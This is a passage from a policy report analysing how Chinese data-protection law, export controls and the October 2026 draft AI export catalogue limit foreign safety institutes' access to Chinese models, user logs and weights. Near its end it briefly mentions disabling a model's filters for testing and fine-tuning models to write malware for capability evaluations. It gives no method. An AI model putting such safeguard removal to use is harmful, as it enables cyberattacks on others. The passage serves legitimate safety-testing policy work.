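DeepSeek and Alibaba cannot rely on this, because the 2025 list for Zhejiang, their home province, covered only business-to-business e-commerce and payment clearing and settlement. In September 2025 the Ministry of Commerce, the CAC and seven other agencies called for work on a single national list for the zones, which could extend Beijing's limits to other cities.

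Five of the zones, including Beijing and Zhejiang, also have a rule that could make exports harder. According to Huld, their reference guides treat ordinary personal information about more than 10 million people as important data. A popular chatbot could have that many users. Officials might then demand a security assessment even for a sample of 50,000 users, on the grounds that it comes from an important database.

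### What anonymisation changes

Anonymised information is not personal information, so if the developer anonymised all 2 million logs, it could send them without getting consent or using any of the three routes. It would only have to check that they are not important data. But the standard in Article 73 is demanding, because anonymisation must make it impossible both to identify specific people and to restore the original information. If someone could still identify people by using additional information, the logs are only "de-identified", and the law applies in full.

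For example, a developer might replace every account name with a random number and keep the table that links the two. This is only de-identification. Deleting the table helps, but users may also identify themselves in what they write, by pasting in a CV or by describing a rare illness and mentioning the village where they live. Software can remove names and phone numbers, but it will miss some identifying details in 2 million conversations, and any log that contains one remains personal information.

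An institute can often learn what it needs without full conversations. The developer could count how often users asked for help with cyberattacks and how often the model complied, and send only the totals. These contain almost no personal information, but the institute has to trust the developer's counting. The developer's staff could also rewrite typical requests in their own words for the institute to try on the model.

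### Do a model's weights contain personal information?

Language models sometimes memorise parts of their training data. If a tester can prompt a model to print a real person's phone number, the weights must contain that number in some form. The definitions in Articles 4 and 73 do not mention such cases, although Article 62 tasks the CAC with arranging special rules for personal information in AI.

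The law's text partly supports the view that a phone number memorised by a model is personal information. Article 4 covers information recorded "electronically or by other means", and the model's weights are an electronic record from which someone can recover the number. Training therefore has not anonymised the number, since anonymisation must be irreversible.

The law does not necessarily treat a model's whole weights file as personal information. The vast majority of what a model learns concerns no particular person, and nobody can read a phone number directly from the weights. The thresholds would also be almost impossible to apply, because a developer cannot count the people whose details a model has memorised. Much of what it memorises comes from public websites, and the law treats such information more leniently.

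The strongest argument against the broad reading is that regulators have let developers publish open-weight models. Article 25 forbids companies to disclose personal information without separate consent, so if weights were personal information, a developer would need consent from everyone whose details its model had memorised before publishing it. Regulators therefore probably do not class a general model's weights as personal information, just as they probably do not class them as important data. They would have more reason to do so if a developer had fine-tuned a model on hospital records or private messages and the model repeated them.

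### Foreign authorities, the blacklist and penalties

Article 41 largely repeats, for personal information, the ban in Article 36 of the Data Security Law, and leaves it equally unclear whether a safety institute is a law-enforcement body. The ban applies to any volume of data. If the EU AI Office asked for the logs of ten users, the developer would very likely need approval, even though it could send the same logs to a university without using any of the three routes.

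Under Article 42, the CAC can put a foreign organisation on a public blacklist and restrict or ban transfers of personal information to it if the organisation has handled personal information in a way that violates Chinese citizens' rights or harms China's national security or public interest. An institute might risk this by passing chat logs to an intelligence agency, or by publishing conversations in which readers could recognise the users. It could then lose access to personal information from every Chinese developer.

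Article 43 lets China retaliate against countries that discriminate against it in the protection of personal information, much like a similar clause in the Data Security Law. Beijing could already invoke Article 43 against the United States. Executive Order 14117 restricts flows of sensitive information abroad, as Deloitte notes, and China is one of the countries the order targets.

The penalties are heavier than under the Data Security Law. For a serious violation, the authorities can fine a company up to 50 million yuan (about 7 million US dollars) or 5% of its previous year's revenue, and can suspend its business or have its licences revoked. They can fine the managers responsible up to 1 million yuan each and bar them from senior posts for a time. Users can also sue, and the company must pay for the harm unless it proves it was not at fault.

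The authorities enforce these rules. In September 2025 they penalised the fashion company Dior for sending personal information to its French parent without approval, according to Cory's (2026) *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*. If a transfer within one company can lead to a penalty, a developer's lawyers will be at least as careful about a transfer to a foreign government.

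### Prompts that travel to China

When a foreign tester uses a model on a server in China, the prompts enter the country and the answers leave it. If a prompt contains a real person's details, the developer is processing personal information in China, so the law applies even if that person has never been there. Under the March 2024 provisions, a company that collects personal information abroad and processes it in China can send it out again without using any of the three routes, as long as the processing adds no personal information or important data from inside China.

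A test for privacy leaks could break that condition, because it checks whether the model reveals details about real people. If an answer contained the medical history of someone in Shanghai, the developer would in theory have exported sensitive personal information, which requires at least a contract or certification. No company could run a chatbot for foreign customers under that reading, so regulators are unlikely to adopt it.

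A testing institute has more reason to worry about who can read its prompts. Cory argues that China has no independent court to limit the state's access to data and no requirement to disclose that access. The institute should therefore use invented people in its prompts and assume that Chinese officials may see its test questions.

### Which kinds of access the law affects

The law mainly affects training data and user logs. Sharing raw logs with a foreign tester requires users' consent, which a study of misuse can rarely obtain, and sending large sets of web data abroad will usually require a security assessment. Query access involves almost no personal information if the tester's prompts use invented people. The law probably does not restrict access to the weights of general models. Internal test results seldom contain personal information beyond staff names and user quotations, which the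 developer can remove.

Inspectors of a training run can read power meters, chip records and code without seeing much personal information, but they may need to open the dataset to check what the model learned from. If they did so in a secure room in Hangzhou and took nothing away, the developer might avoid exporting the data. Article 23 would still require the developer to get individuals' separate consent before sharing their personal information with another organisation that decides for itself how to use it. The developer could avoid this requirement by hiring the inspectors to process the data on its behalf under Article 21. The inspectors would then have to keep to the purposes and methods agreed with the developer and work under its supervision, so they would be poorly placed to check whether it is telling the truth.

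## How did algorithms become a controlled export in 2020, and how has the control been used?

In August 2020 the Chinese government added several AI technologies to its catalogue of restricted exports, including the type of algorithm that chooses videos for TikTok's users. A company now needs a licence to transfer these technologies abroad. The control gave Beijing a say in the sale of TikTok's American business, but the government used a different law to undo the sale of the AI company Manus. Neither case involved a safety test. Under the current catalogue, a developer probably needs a licence to send a foreign tester the code of a recommendation algorithm, but not that of a general chatbot.

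### The catalogue and the Export Control Law

The catalogue is based on the Foreign Trade Law, whose latest revision took effect on 1 March 2026, and the Regulations on the Administration of Technology Import and Export, in force since 2002. Article 2 of the Regulations defines a technology export as a transfer of technology out of China through trade, investment, or economic and technological cooperation. This includes patent licences, technical services and the transfer of technical secrets, such as unpublished source code.

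Companies may freely export any technology that is not in the catalogue, but they must register the contract. Jing, Li and colleagues, lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, explain that exporters have 60 days after the contract takes effect to register it, and that the authorities process the registration within three working days.

The catalogue serves trade policy as well as security. According to CISTEC, a Japanese centre for export controls, China introduced it as it joined the World Trade Organization and opened up its technology trade. It covers panda breeding and recipes for calligraphy ink as well as lasers and drones. Officials can therefore refuse a licence to protect a Chinese industry, even if the export poses no military risk.

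The Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, controls military, nuclear and dual-use items (those with both civilian and military uses) under a separate system. Jing and colleagues compared the catalogue with a July 2020 draft of that law, and the differences shown here remained in the enacted version.

| | Export catalogue | Export Control Law |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an export | A transfer abroad through trade, investment or cooperation | Also providing a controlled item to a foreign person or organisation |
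| What the exporter must submit | An application before negotiations, then the signed contract | The contract and usually a statement of who will use the item and for what |
| How to challenge a refusal | Administrative review or a lawsuit | Administrative review only |

If large models were classed as dual-use items under the Export Control Law, a developer might need a licence just to explain one to a British visitor in Hangzhou. Foreign inspectors also face more resistance under that law. In June 2026 MOFCOM set up a channel for reporting violations of its export controls on strategic minerals. Reportable acts include improperly agreeing to a foreign government's request for access or on-site checks, according to Zhong Lun's *China’s Export Control Landscape in the First Half of 2026*.

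### How a company gets a licence

A Hangzhou company that wanted to give the source code of its video-recommendation algorithm to a British safety institute would apply to Zhejiang's commerce department for an export licence, because MOFCOM delegated these licences to the provinces in 2007.

1. If the code contains state secrets, the company first has to pass a secrecy review.
2. The company applies for permission before it begins "substantive negotiations" with the institute.
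3. The commerce and science departments have 30 working days to decide. They consider trade and industrial policy, national security and China's international commitments. If they approve, the commerce department issues a letter of intent, which is valid for three years.
4. The company and the institute negotiate and sign a contract.
5. The company submits the letter, the contract, a list of the technical documents and proof of both parties' legal status. The commerce department has 15 working days to check that the contract is genuine and to grant or refuse the licence. The contract takes effect on the day the department issues the licence.

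The two reviews can take 45 working days in total, compared with 57 for important data, and the negotiations take additional time. If the parties later change the main terms, the company has to apply again.

This sequence suits the sale of a finished technology better than a safety test. An institute usually needs detailed talks with a developer to work out which code it wants to see, but the developer is not allowed to hold such talks until it has the letter of intent. Han Kun's *Brief Analysis of China's Technology Export Management System* describes the same problem in mergers, where companies commonly agree on a deal before applying for the licence. An institute could begin with a general discussion of its methods, but the Regulations do not specify when a discussion becomes substantive.

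A company that exports restricted technology without a licence can be fined one to five times its illegal gains, and MOFCOM can revoke its permission to trade abroad. A free safety test produces no gains on which to base a fine, so a developer would worry more about criminal penalties. Prosecutors can bring charges such as smuggling, illegal business operations or leaking state secrets. Jing and colleagues note that smuggling prohibited goods can bring a prison sentence of up to 15 years.

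### The AI technologies in the catalogue

The ministries announced the new restrictions on 28 August 2020, in their first revision of the catalogue since 2008. *China Amended its Technology Export Catalogue* (Ren, Huo and colleagues, 2020) counts 53 changed items. The ministries removed 4 prohibited and 5 restricted items, added 23 restricted items and rewrote 21 others.

The ministries added the AI technologies to an existing restricted item, information processing technology, as five new "control points", which define what an item covers. CSET's *Revisions to the Content of the Catalog* translates the best-known point as "personalized recommendation technology based on data analysis". Another is "artificial intelligence (AI) interactive interface technology", and the other three are speech synthesis, the automatic scoring of spoken language and the automatic marking of exams.

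The ministries issued a new full catalogue on 21 December 2023 and repealed the 2020 changes in the same announcement. They narrowed most of the AI points but described recommendation technology in more detail. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* (2025) reports that the July 2025 revision mainly added battery and lithium technologies and removed traditional Chinese architecture. That revision did not change the AI points, so the 2023 wording still applies. The table compares the 2020 and 2023 wording, using CSET's translations.

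| Technology | August 2020 | Since December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Speech synthesis | Restricted for any language | Restricted only if specialised for Chinese or China's minority languages |
| AI interactive interfaces | Restricted for any language; includes speech recognition and "interactive understanding technology" | Restricted only if specialised for Chinese or China's minority languages |
| Scoring of spoken language | Restricted | No longer listed separately |
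| Marking of exams | Restricted, including for Chinese and English exams | Restricted only if specialised for Chinese or China's minority languages |
| Personalised recommendation | Restricted, without further details | Restricted, with examples such as learning users' preferences and matching content to them |

The language limit helps anyone who wants to test a chatbot. DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models work in Chinese, English and many other languages, so an official would struggle to call them specialised for Chinese. A voice assistant designed only for Tibetan speakers, however, would be restricted. Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots* likewise warns against claiming that the catalogue controls all AI technology.

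Some controlled items that do not mention AI could still affect foreign testing of AI models. One item added in 2020, information countermeasure technology, includes methods for finding software vulnerabilities and writing malicious code. A developer that built special tools to help its model find vulnerabilities might need a licence to share them with a foreign institute that tests models for cyberattack skills.

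An older item restricts software for supercomputers that perform at least 97 trillion operations per second. A single modern AI chip can exceed this speed at the low precision common in AI training, so the item, read literally, could cover much of the software that coordinates a training run. The drafters were probably thinking of scientific supercomputers, but the text does not exclude AI data centres.

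### TikTok

Two weeks before the 2020 revision, the US government had ordered TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app's American business. The day after the revision, the state news agency Xinhua quoted trade professor Cui Fan as saying that the points on interactive interfaces and recommendation might affect ByteDance. According to the American law firm Steptoe, he urged the company to consider whether it needed to suspend its negotiations. CSET's translator suggests that Xinhua quoted a professor instead of an official so that the government could still allow the sale.

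MOFCOM called the revision routine and denied that it targeted any company (Zhong, 2020, *'No bias in tech export curbs'*). The government had begun consulting on changes to the catalogue in 2018, before the dispute over TikTok. But the timing suited the government well, because an American buyer now needed Chinese approval to get TikTok's algorithm.

The sale did not go ahead. In 2024 the US Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok unless ByteDance gave up control of the American business. At talks in Madrid in September 2025, the US and Chinese governments agreed on the outline of a deal. Chinese officials said the deal included licensing the algorithm, and that China would review the technology export under its own laws.

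The deal closed on 22 January 2026. A new joint venture became responsible for American users' data, content moderation and the security of the algorithm. ByteDance kept 19.9% of the venture, while the software company Oracle and the investors Silver Lake and MGX took 15% each. ByteDance licenses the recommendation algorithm to the joint venture, which retrains and tests it on American users' data.

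ByteDance kept ownership of the algorithm under this arrangement, but the catalogue still applied because licensing technology to a foreign company is also a technology export. It is unclear whether ByteDance followed the ordinary provincial procedure or whether the agreement between the two governments effectively replaced it.

The outcome is somewhat encouraging for testers. China allowed a foreign-controlled company to retrain and test a restricted algorithm, which is more access than most safety institutes would request. But it did so only after years of American pressure and as part of wider trade talks. The United States could threaten to ban the app from one of its largest markets, and a safety institute has no comparable leverage.

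### Manus

Manus is an AI agent that plans and carries out tasks by itself. Engineers at Butterfly Effect, a Beijing company, developed the early version, and a related company in Singapore now operates it. The developers released Manus in March 2025 and moved their headquarters and core team to Singapore in the middle of the year. In December, they announced that Manus was joining Meta. Press reports cited in Associated Press' *Meta claims ‘no continuing Chinese ownership interests in Manus AI’* (2025) put the price at more than 2 billion dollars.

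On 8 January 2026 MOFCOM said it would assess whether the purchase complied with rules on export control, technology exports, outbound investment, data transfers and cross-border mergers. In March the authorities summoned two of the founders to Beijing and barred them from leaving the country, according to the law firm Shumaker.

On 27 April the office that reviews the security of foreign investments prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it. The office belongs to the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. The decision, as reported in Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026), referred to "laws and regulations" without naming a particular law or giving any reasons.

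By June, Meta had stopped sharing data with Manus and separated the two companies' operations. On 11 August Manus announced that it would become independent again and delete some data going back to late December, according to Alliance News' *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026). Manus has since resumed business under its founders.

Lawyers have had to infer the decision's legal basis from which office issued it. Chambers concludes that the government applied the 2021 measures on security reviews of foreign investment, and that MOFCOM mentioned the other rules only as matters to assess. Free Malaysia Today's *China tightens overseas investment rules after blocking Meta-Manus deal* (2026) reports instead that the authorities had accused the parties of breaking unspecified outbound investment laws. Chambers' account is more convincing because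 it separates official statements from press reports.

The government may have had practical reasons not to use the export catalogue. Manus is not obviously specialised for Chinese, and much of the technology had probably left China months before Meta bought the company. The export rules also focus on fines and prosecution, while the investment measures expressly allow the government to reverse a completed purchase. In *The Meta-Manus deal*, Zhou (2026) thinks worries about technology exports helped motivate the prohibition. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that Manus' technology was in the catalogue.

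Outbound investment rules in force since 1 July 2026 make it harder to repeat what Manus did. According to Zhong Lun, they extend the technology export rules to transfers within an investment, for example when a Chinese company gives technology to a foreign business in return for shares. Free Malaysia Today reports that they also ban companies from moving staff in sensitive sectors abroad without approval. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026) also connects the October 2026 draft on large models to the Manus case.

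A safety institute that only tests a model makes no investment, so neither the investment review nor the new outbound rules should apply to it. Both could still affect a developer that tried to move a model and its safety team to Singapore to make testing easier. The Manus decision suggests that Beijing would consider where the developer built the model, not just where the company is registered. The travel ban on the founders would also make other managers reluctant to attempt such a move.

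### Is showing an algorithm to a foreign tester an export?

The Regulations contain no exemption for safety testing. Whether a tester's access counts as a restricted export depends on what the developer shares, under what arrangement, and whether it leaves China.

The export control applies only to technology, so it does not cover a test in which an institute creates accounts for imaginary teenagers and records which videos the app shows them. The institute learns what the algorithm does without receiving the algorithm. The developer's own results from such tests would probably not count as technology either, unless they revealed how the algorithm works. Source code, weights and detailed design documents do count, because an engineer could use them to build a competing product. The catalogue clearly covers these items for a recommendation algorithm.

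Before December 2023, it was less clear whether the control covered chatbots, because "interactive understanding technology" could have described almost any of them. Alibaba still published the weights of its first Qwen models in August 2023, and there is no public sign that officials objected. As with the data laws, this suggests that officials did not consider general language models restricted, even under the broader wording, though it is weaker evidence about private transfers to a foreign government.

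Sending code from Hangzhou to London is clearly a transfer abroad. Letting someone in London read it on a server in Hangzhou probably is too, because the reader learns the technical secret. The hardest case is a tester who travels to Hangzhou, reads the code in a secure room and goes home without a copy. Steptoe noted in 2020 that it was uncertain whether the catalogue covered disclosure to foreigners inside China. An official could argue that the tester takes the technology abroad by remembering it, especially after studying the code for weeks. This argument would be much weaker if the developer ran the tester's programs and showed only the results.

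The developer could also argue that a free safety test is not trade, investment, or economic and technological cooperation. Jing and colleagues partly support this argument, since they read the catalogue as covering only transfers in economic activities. But Steptoe reports that MOFCOM interprets the definition to include all means of transfer, and a signed testing agreement could easily count as technological cooperation. Relying on the narrower reading would be unwise because the possible penalties include prison.

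The table applies these arguments to the catalogue as it has stood since December 2023. It does not cover the October 2026 draft or the interim registration that accompanies it.

| What the foreign tester gets | Recommendation algorithm | General chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the public product | No licence | No licence |
| Test scores that do not reveal the design | Probably no licence | Probably no licence |
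| A demonstration in China, without seeing the code | Probably no licence | Probably no licence |
| A chance to read the code in China | Unclear | Probably no licence |
| A copy of unpublished code or weights abroad | Licence very likely required | Probably no licence, but the developer may have to register the contract |

Oracle's review of TikTok is a partial precedent for letting foreigners examine a restricted algorithm. From 2022, Oracle reviewed TikTok's source code and recommendation system in the United States, as part of ByteDance's attempt to reassure the American government. The catalogue already restricted recommendation technology, but the Chinese government did not publicly object. Some of the code may already have been outside China, and the government may have consented privately, so another developer could not safely assume that a similar review needs no licence.

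A developer that is unsure whether it needs a licence can submit its documents to the provincial commerce department and ask. The department's answer can reflect details of the planned test that a general reading of the catalogue would miss. But asking also gives officials a chance to object to a test they might never have noticed.

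## What would the October 2026 draft change for model testing?

The draft would not restrict query access or weights that anyone can already download. However, a developer would need a licence to send a foreign tester the unreleased weights of a very large model, and could not send some models and hacking tools abroad at all. These rules are still a proposal, but since 16 October 2026 developers have had to register such transfers with MOFCOM in advance.

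### Where the draft came from

In June 2026, the Chinese government began closed-door talks with companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance about limiting foreign access to advanced models, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. MOFCOM led the talks, and the state planning agency took part. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. The American government was considering similar limits. That month, the US Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most powerful models, a restriction it later lifted, according to Chan's (2026) *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*.

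The October draft is much closer to the lenient end of that range. In MOFCOM's Announcement No. 48 (2026), the commerce and science ministries propose adding 40 technologies to the export catalogue: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. They would prohibit the export of 14 and restrict the other 26. The public could comment until 15 November. The ministries had not published a final catalogue by 28 October, according to Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), and none seems to have appeared since.

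### The registration duty already in force

Until the revised catalogue takes effect, companies must register on a MOFCOM website before they export any technology on the draft list. This includes exports that they have begun but not completed. A company has to register in four situations:

- It transfers ownership of the technology abroad, for example by transferring intellectual property.
- It licenses technology located in China for use abroad.
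- A foreign person or organisation becomes the owner or actual controller of technology located in China.
- MOFCOM explicitly requires registration, for example by sending a notice.

The company would have to name the recipient and the destination and describe the technology, its intended use and its expected value. If a British safety institute wanted a model's weights, MOFCOM would learn of the request and its purpose before the developer sent them. Under the ordinary rules, MOFCOM might not learn of an export of unrestricted technology until after the contract took effect.

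Token Runner points out that registration is not a licence. The announcement sets no waiting period and gives no grounds for refusal. Read literally, it even lets a developer export a technology that the draft would prohibit, as long as the developer registers first and no existing law forbids the export. But officials who learn of a planned transfer can use their other powers, for example by notifying the developer that the files are important data.

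MOFCOM's spokesperson said each company has to decide for itself whether its technology is on the list, although it can consult the two ministries. An unsure developer will probably register, because registering is a small burden and wrongly failing to do so could damage its relations with the ministry.

### The AI technologies on the draft list

The table covers the items that matter most for testing. It combines Token Runner's and 荣's descriptions of the draft's annex with the ministry's summary. The draft also covers chip design and some other technologies.

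| Technology | Proposed status | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Large models trained on core data | Prohibited | The developer offers the model as a service |
| Large models trained on important data | Restricted | The developer offers the model as a service; there is an exception at 0.1% |
| Core technology of the most advanced models | Restricted | At least 10^26 training operations, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a global top-ten rank |
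| Advanced AI agents | Restricted | For example, splitting a task into at least 20 steps, coordinating at least 60 agents, or using at least 200 tools |
| Agents for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Prohibited | The agent reaches the performance levels for restricted agents |
| Computing clusters | Restricted | More than 10,000 AI chips |
| AI that generates and mutates malicious code | Prohibited | No threshold in the ministry's summary |
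| AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities | Restricted | No threshold in the ministry's summary |

The 0.1% exception presumably covers models whose training data contain no more than 0.1% important data. In a large training set, that could still be a great deal of text. Developers also benefit from the CAC's rule that they may treat data as general unless officials have told them otherwise.

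For the most advanced models, the restriction covers the weights, checkpoints (versions saved during training), code and training methods. A model falls into this group if it meets any one of the three conditions. The number of parameters is the easiest condition to check, because anyone who has the weights can count them. According to 荣, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 each have more than 2 trillion parameters. The ministry has not named any models.

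An outsider has to estimate the number of training operations or rely on the developer's records. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or part of a word) times the number of training tokens. Many very large models use only a small part of their parameters for each token. Suppose a model has 3 trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them for each token and trains on 40 trillion tokens. Its training takes about 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 operations, roughly an eighth of the threshold. The draft would still restrict this model because of its size.

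The top-ten condition is the hardest to apply. Token Runner reports that the annex refers to mainstream public evaluations at the time of export. A model's status could therefore change within weeks as competitors release better models, and different evaluations can produce different rankings. An unreleased model usually has no public ranking. Its developer could estimate its rank by running the public tests privately, but a cautious company would treat any strong new model as restricted.

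The item on computing clusters would also matter to anyone inspecting a training run. It covers the technology for connecting the chips, scheduling communication between them and keeping the run going when some of them fail. An inspector could check power use without learning about this technology, but might need to read restricted code to confirm what the cluster was computing.

### What stays free and what gets an automatic licence

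Running a restricted model on servers abroad counts as an export because the technology leaves China, but letting foreigners use the model through an API, an app or a website does not. The ministry also excludes cloud software built on the model and lightweight versions that run on users' own devices.

The controls would also exclude technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. The first release of a new open-weight model would still need an automatic licence, which officials grant on filing without reviewing the case individually.

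The ministry lists several other situations that would qualify for automatic licences or similar help, according to Xie and Huang. Three of them could matter for testing:

- A Chinese company exports AI technology to a data centre that it built and runs abroad.
- The export is for joint research and development using resources abroad.
- The export is for work on international standards.

Members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, an international body that China proposed in 2025, would receive additional help with technology they need for capacity building, technology sharing and joint rule-making. A safety institute in a member country could describe a shared testing programme as serving one of these purposes. Institutes in other countries would have to use the general routes.

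The ministry's exclusion of API access refers only to *restricted* models and does not mention models trained on core data, which the draft would prohibit exporting. Because the prohibition specifically describes models offered as a service, an official could argue that it bans even foreign queries. An ordinary public chatbot is unlikely to have been trained on core data, but a model adapted for the army or a ministry might have been.

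### Case 1: Querying an unreleased model

Suppose a developer in Hangzhou trains a model with 2.5 trillion parameters without using core data. A month before release, the developer lets a British safety institute query the model through a private API.

The developer would not need an export licence under the draft. The model is restricted, but its weights stay in China, and the ministry excluded API access without distinguishing between released and unreleased models. The developer probably does not have to register the test under current rules either, because it is not transferring the technology or licensing it for use abroad.

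The developer also would not need a licence to switch off its filters for the test or to let the institute fine-tune the model through the API, because the modified weights would stay on the same servers.

However, if the developer ran the test from its own data centre in Singapore, it would first have to copy the weights there, which counts as an export. It could probably get an automatic licence because it controls the data centre, but it could avoid the export by using a server in China.

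### Case 2: Receiving the weights before release

If the institute wanted to run the same model on its own computers in London, sending the file there would clearly move restricted technology abroad. At present the developer has to register the transfer first. If the ministries adopt the draft unchanged, the developer will need a licence.

Unless the transfer qualified for an automatic licence, the developer would have to use the ordinary procedure, in which official reviews can take 45 working days. The licence might well arrive after the model's release. If the developer had published the weights by then, the institute could just download them.

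A smaller model would be easier to share. Suppose it has 500 billion parameters, took 2 × 10^25 operations to train, and ranks well outside the global top ten. If its developer used no important data, the draft would not restrict the weights, and the developer would only have to register the contract under the ordinary rules.

The developer could also copy the larger model to its own data centre in Singapore under an automatic licence and run the institute's programs there. The institute could then study the model's internal state without receiving the model file, and its confidential test questions would not enter China. An official might still object if the institute's staff could read the weights directly instead of seeing only the results of their programs.

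### Case 3: Downloading a 2.8-trillion-parameter model

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was then the world's largest open-source model, according to Science and Technology Daily's *国产开源大模型参数规模冲击新高度* (2026). It is well above the draft's size threshold, but its weights were public before the ministries announced the draft. A foreign institute can therefore download, run and modify them without Moonshot having to get a licence or register anything.

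荣 likewise concludes that the draft would not substantially restrict the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. The same applies to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which 荣 places in the global top ten although it has only 1.6 trillion parameters. The exclusion does not cover ERNIE 5.0 because Baidu has not published its weights.

Only the published material is exempt. If the institute found a suspicious behaviour in Kimi K3 and asked Moonshot for an unpublished checkpoint from before safety training, the same rules would apply as in the second case. The exemption also would not cover the first release of Kimi K3's successor.

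The institute would be free to run this test, but it would need a lot of hardware. Even at half a byte per parameter, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes, so the institute must spread the model across many chips. For this test, money and equipment are larger obstacles than Chinese law.

### Is lending weights "licensing" or "joint research"?

An institute that tests unreleased weights would normally borrow them for a few weeks, promise not to share them and delete them afterwards. The announcement does not mention such loans. They most naturally count as licensing for use abroad, because the developer keeps ownership and the institute gets permission to use the technology in another country. The lack of payment should not matter. If so, the developer has to register the loan now.

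A loan can be both licensing, which requires registration during the interim period, and joint research, which is a reason to grant an automatic licence once the revised catalogue is in force. A developer could therefore register a loan as licensing today and later apply for an automatic licence for a similar loan as joint research.

To make a convincing case that their work was joint research, the developer and the institute would have to do more than hand over and inspect a model. For example, they could write a plan to develop a new method for detecting backdoors, with the institute contributing computing power and staff in London and both sides sharing the results. An ordinary pre-release test fits the phrase "joint research" less well because the institute judges a finished product. However, working together more closely would also make it harder for the institute to show that its judgement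 was independent.

The draft's treatment of biomedicine suggests that the ministries did not intend to make every loan of AI technology easy. For biomedicine, the announcement provides automatic licences or similar help for foreign licensing that does not transfer ownership. It has no such general provision for AI. The ministry also offers easier licensing for biomedical exports needed in public health emergencies or for humanitarian relief, but does not mention AI accidents or safety tests. In the final catalogue, the ministries could add safety testing to the reasons for an automatic licence.

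The standards route might help an institute develop a common test with Chinese developers. The two sides could share the test's code and examples of its results as part of formal standards work. An official would be less likely to accept that setting a standard required a copy of a company's best unreleased weights.

### Testing a model's hacking ability

The draft would restrict AI-assisted vulnerability discovery and prohibit the export of AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code. MOFCOM's spokesperson said such technology could be used against critical infrastructure or government systems, and that non-state actors might obtain it. Safety institutes test models' hacking ability for much the same reason.

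A very broad reading would prohibit exporting the weights of almost any strong coding model, since such a model can write malicious code once somebody removes its safeguards. That ban would contradict the ministry's promise of automatic licences for open-source releases. The ministry probably means purpose-built systems, such as an agent that repeatedly rewrites a virus until antivirus software no longer detects it. A general model would then fall only under the rules for large models.

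Under this narrower reading, an institute could still use an API to ask a general model to attack a simulated network. The model might write a working attack program and send it to London, but the ministry says the draft does not cover products made with controlled technologies. The program is arguably a product of the technology, which is the system that wrote it. A developer might not want to rely on this distinction if the program worked against real software.

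The developer's own testing tools are a bigger problem. To find out how dangerous its model could become, a developer might fine-tune a version of it to write malware and build an agent around that version. The fine-tuned version and its agent match the description of the prohibited item much more closely than the original model does. No licence is available for prohibited technology, so a foreign institute might have to build its own tools and connect them to the model through an API. It would need more time, and might underestimate the danger because it knows the model less well than the developer does.

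The developer could probably share a score, such as how many of 100 test attacks succeeded. Sharing detailed transcripts would be riskier because they may reveal how the tools work. Tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons raise a similar problem, since the draft would also prohibit exporting certain technologies involving disease-causing microbes. A transcript that explained such a technology in detail could be a controlled export, even if the model's weights were freely available.

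### Critics and the first registrations

China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) quotes Ting Peng, a trade lawyer, who warned that the registration duty extends beyond traditional technology transfers and could affect investments and company takeovers. Leonhard Xu, a consultant at Sinolytics in Berlin, noted that the duty applied immediately, even to ongoing exports, but added that export control usually does not mean a ban. Trade expert Wendy Cutler feared that the United States might retaliate, since the two countries had only a fragile trade truce.

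MOFCOM's spokesperson called the revision routine, said it targeted no country and promised that companies could still freely export the vast majority of AI technologies. The ministry also said it had consulted major companies and would remove outdated technologies from the catalogue. Removing outdated technologies matters because the fixed threshold of 2 trillion parameters will cover more models as developers build larger ones. The top-ten condition will not cover more models over time, but it will always restrict the ones that safety institutes most want to test.

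Cui Fan, the professor who commented on ByteDance in 2020, also defended the new draft. He told Global Times that the United States, the EU and Britain manage technology exports too, and that the catalogue helps stop others from "cherry-picking" advanced Chinese technology (*China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, 2026). This defence fits an export to a competitor better than a loan to a safety institute, but the draft does not distinguish between the two.

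On 22 October, six days after the announcement, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV said that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese AI developer, had completed their registrations. They had also completed open-source releases and licensing for use abroad, according to 第一财经's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026). The account was responding to fears that China was turning away from openness, and argued that the ministry had explained what it would not control in more detail than what it would. Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026) quotes the account as saying that AI companies could continue their commercial work "as usual".

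The announcement requires only registration, so AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) went too far in describing this as state approval. Foreigners were also already using DeepSeek's models, as *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out.

MiniMax confirmed to the Hong Kong stock exchange on 23 October that it had registered, Token Runner reports. The registration covers some recently released models and some unreleased ones, according to 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026). A developer can therefore complete the procedure within days, even for an unreleased model. This is encouraging for safety institutes, but officials may react differently when the recipient is part of a foreign government rather than a paying customer.

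The founder of a Chinese AI start-up told 财联社 that companies previously had to guess where the legal limits were, so they often expanded abroad cautiously. If other developers feel the same way, a precise list could make them more willing to work with foreign testers on anything it leaves out. The draft could have this effect for API access, which the ministry has explicitly excluded, but it is less likely to for borrowed weights and hacking tools, where developers would still have to guess where the limits are.

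## How have foreign institutes tested Chinese models so far?

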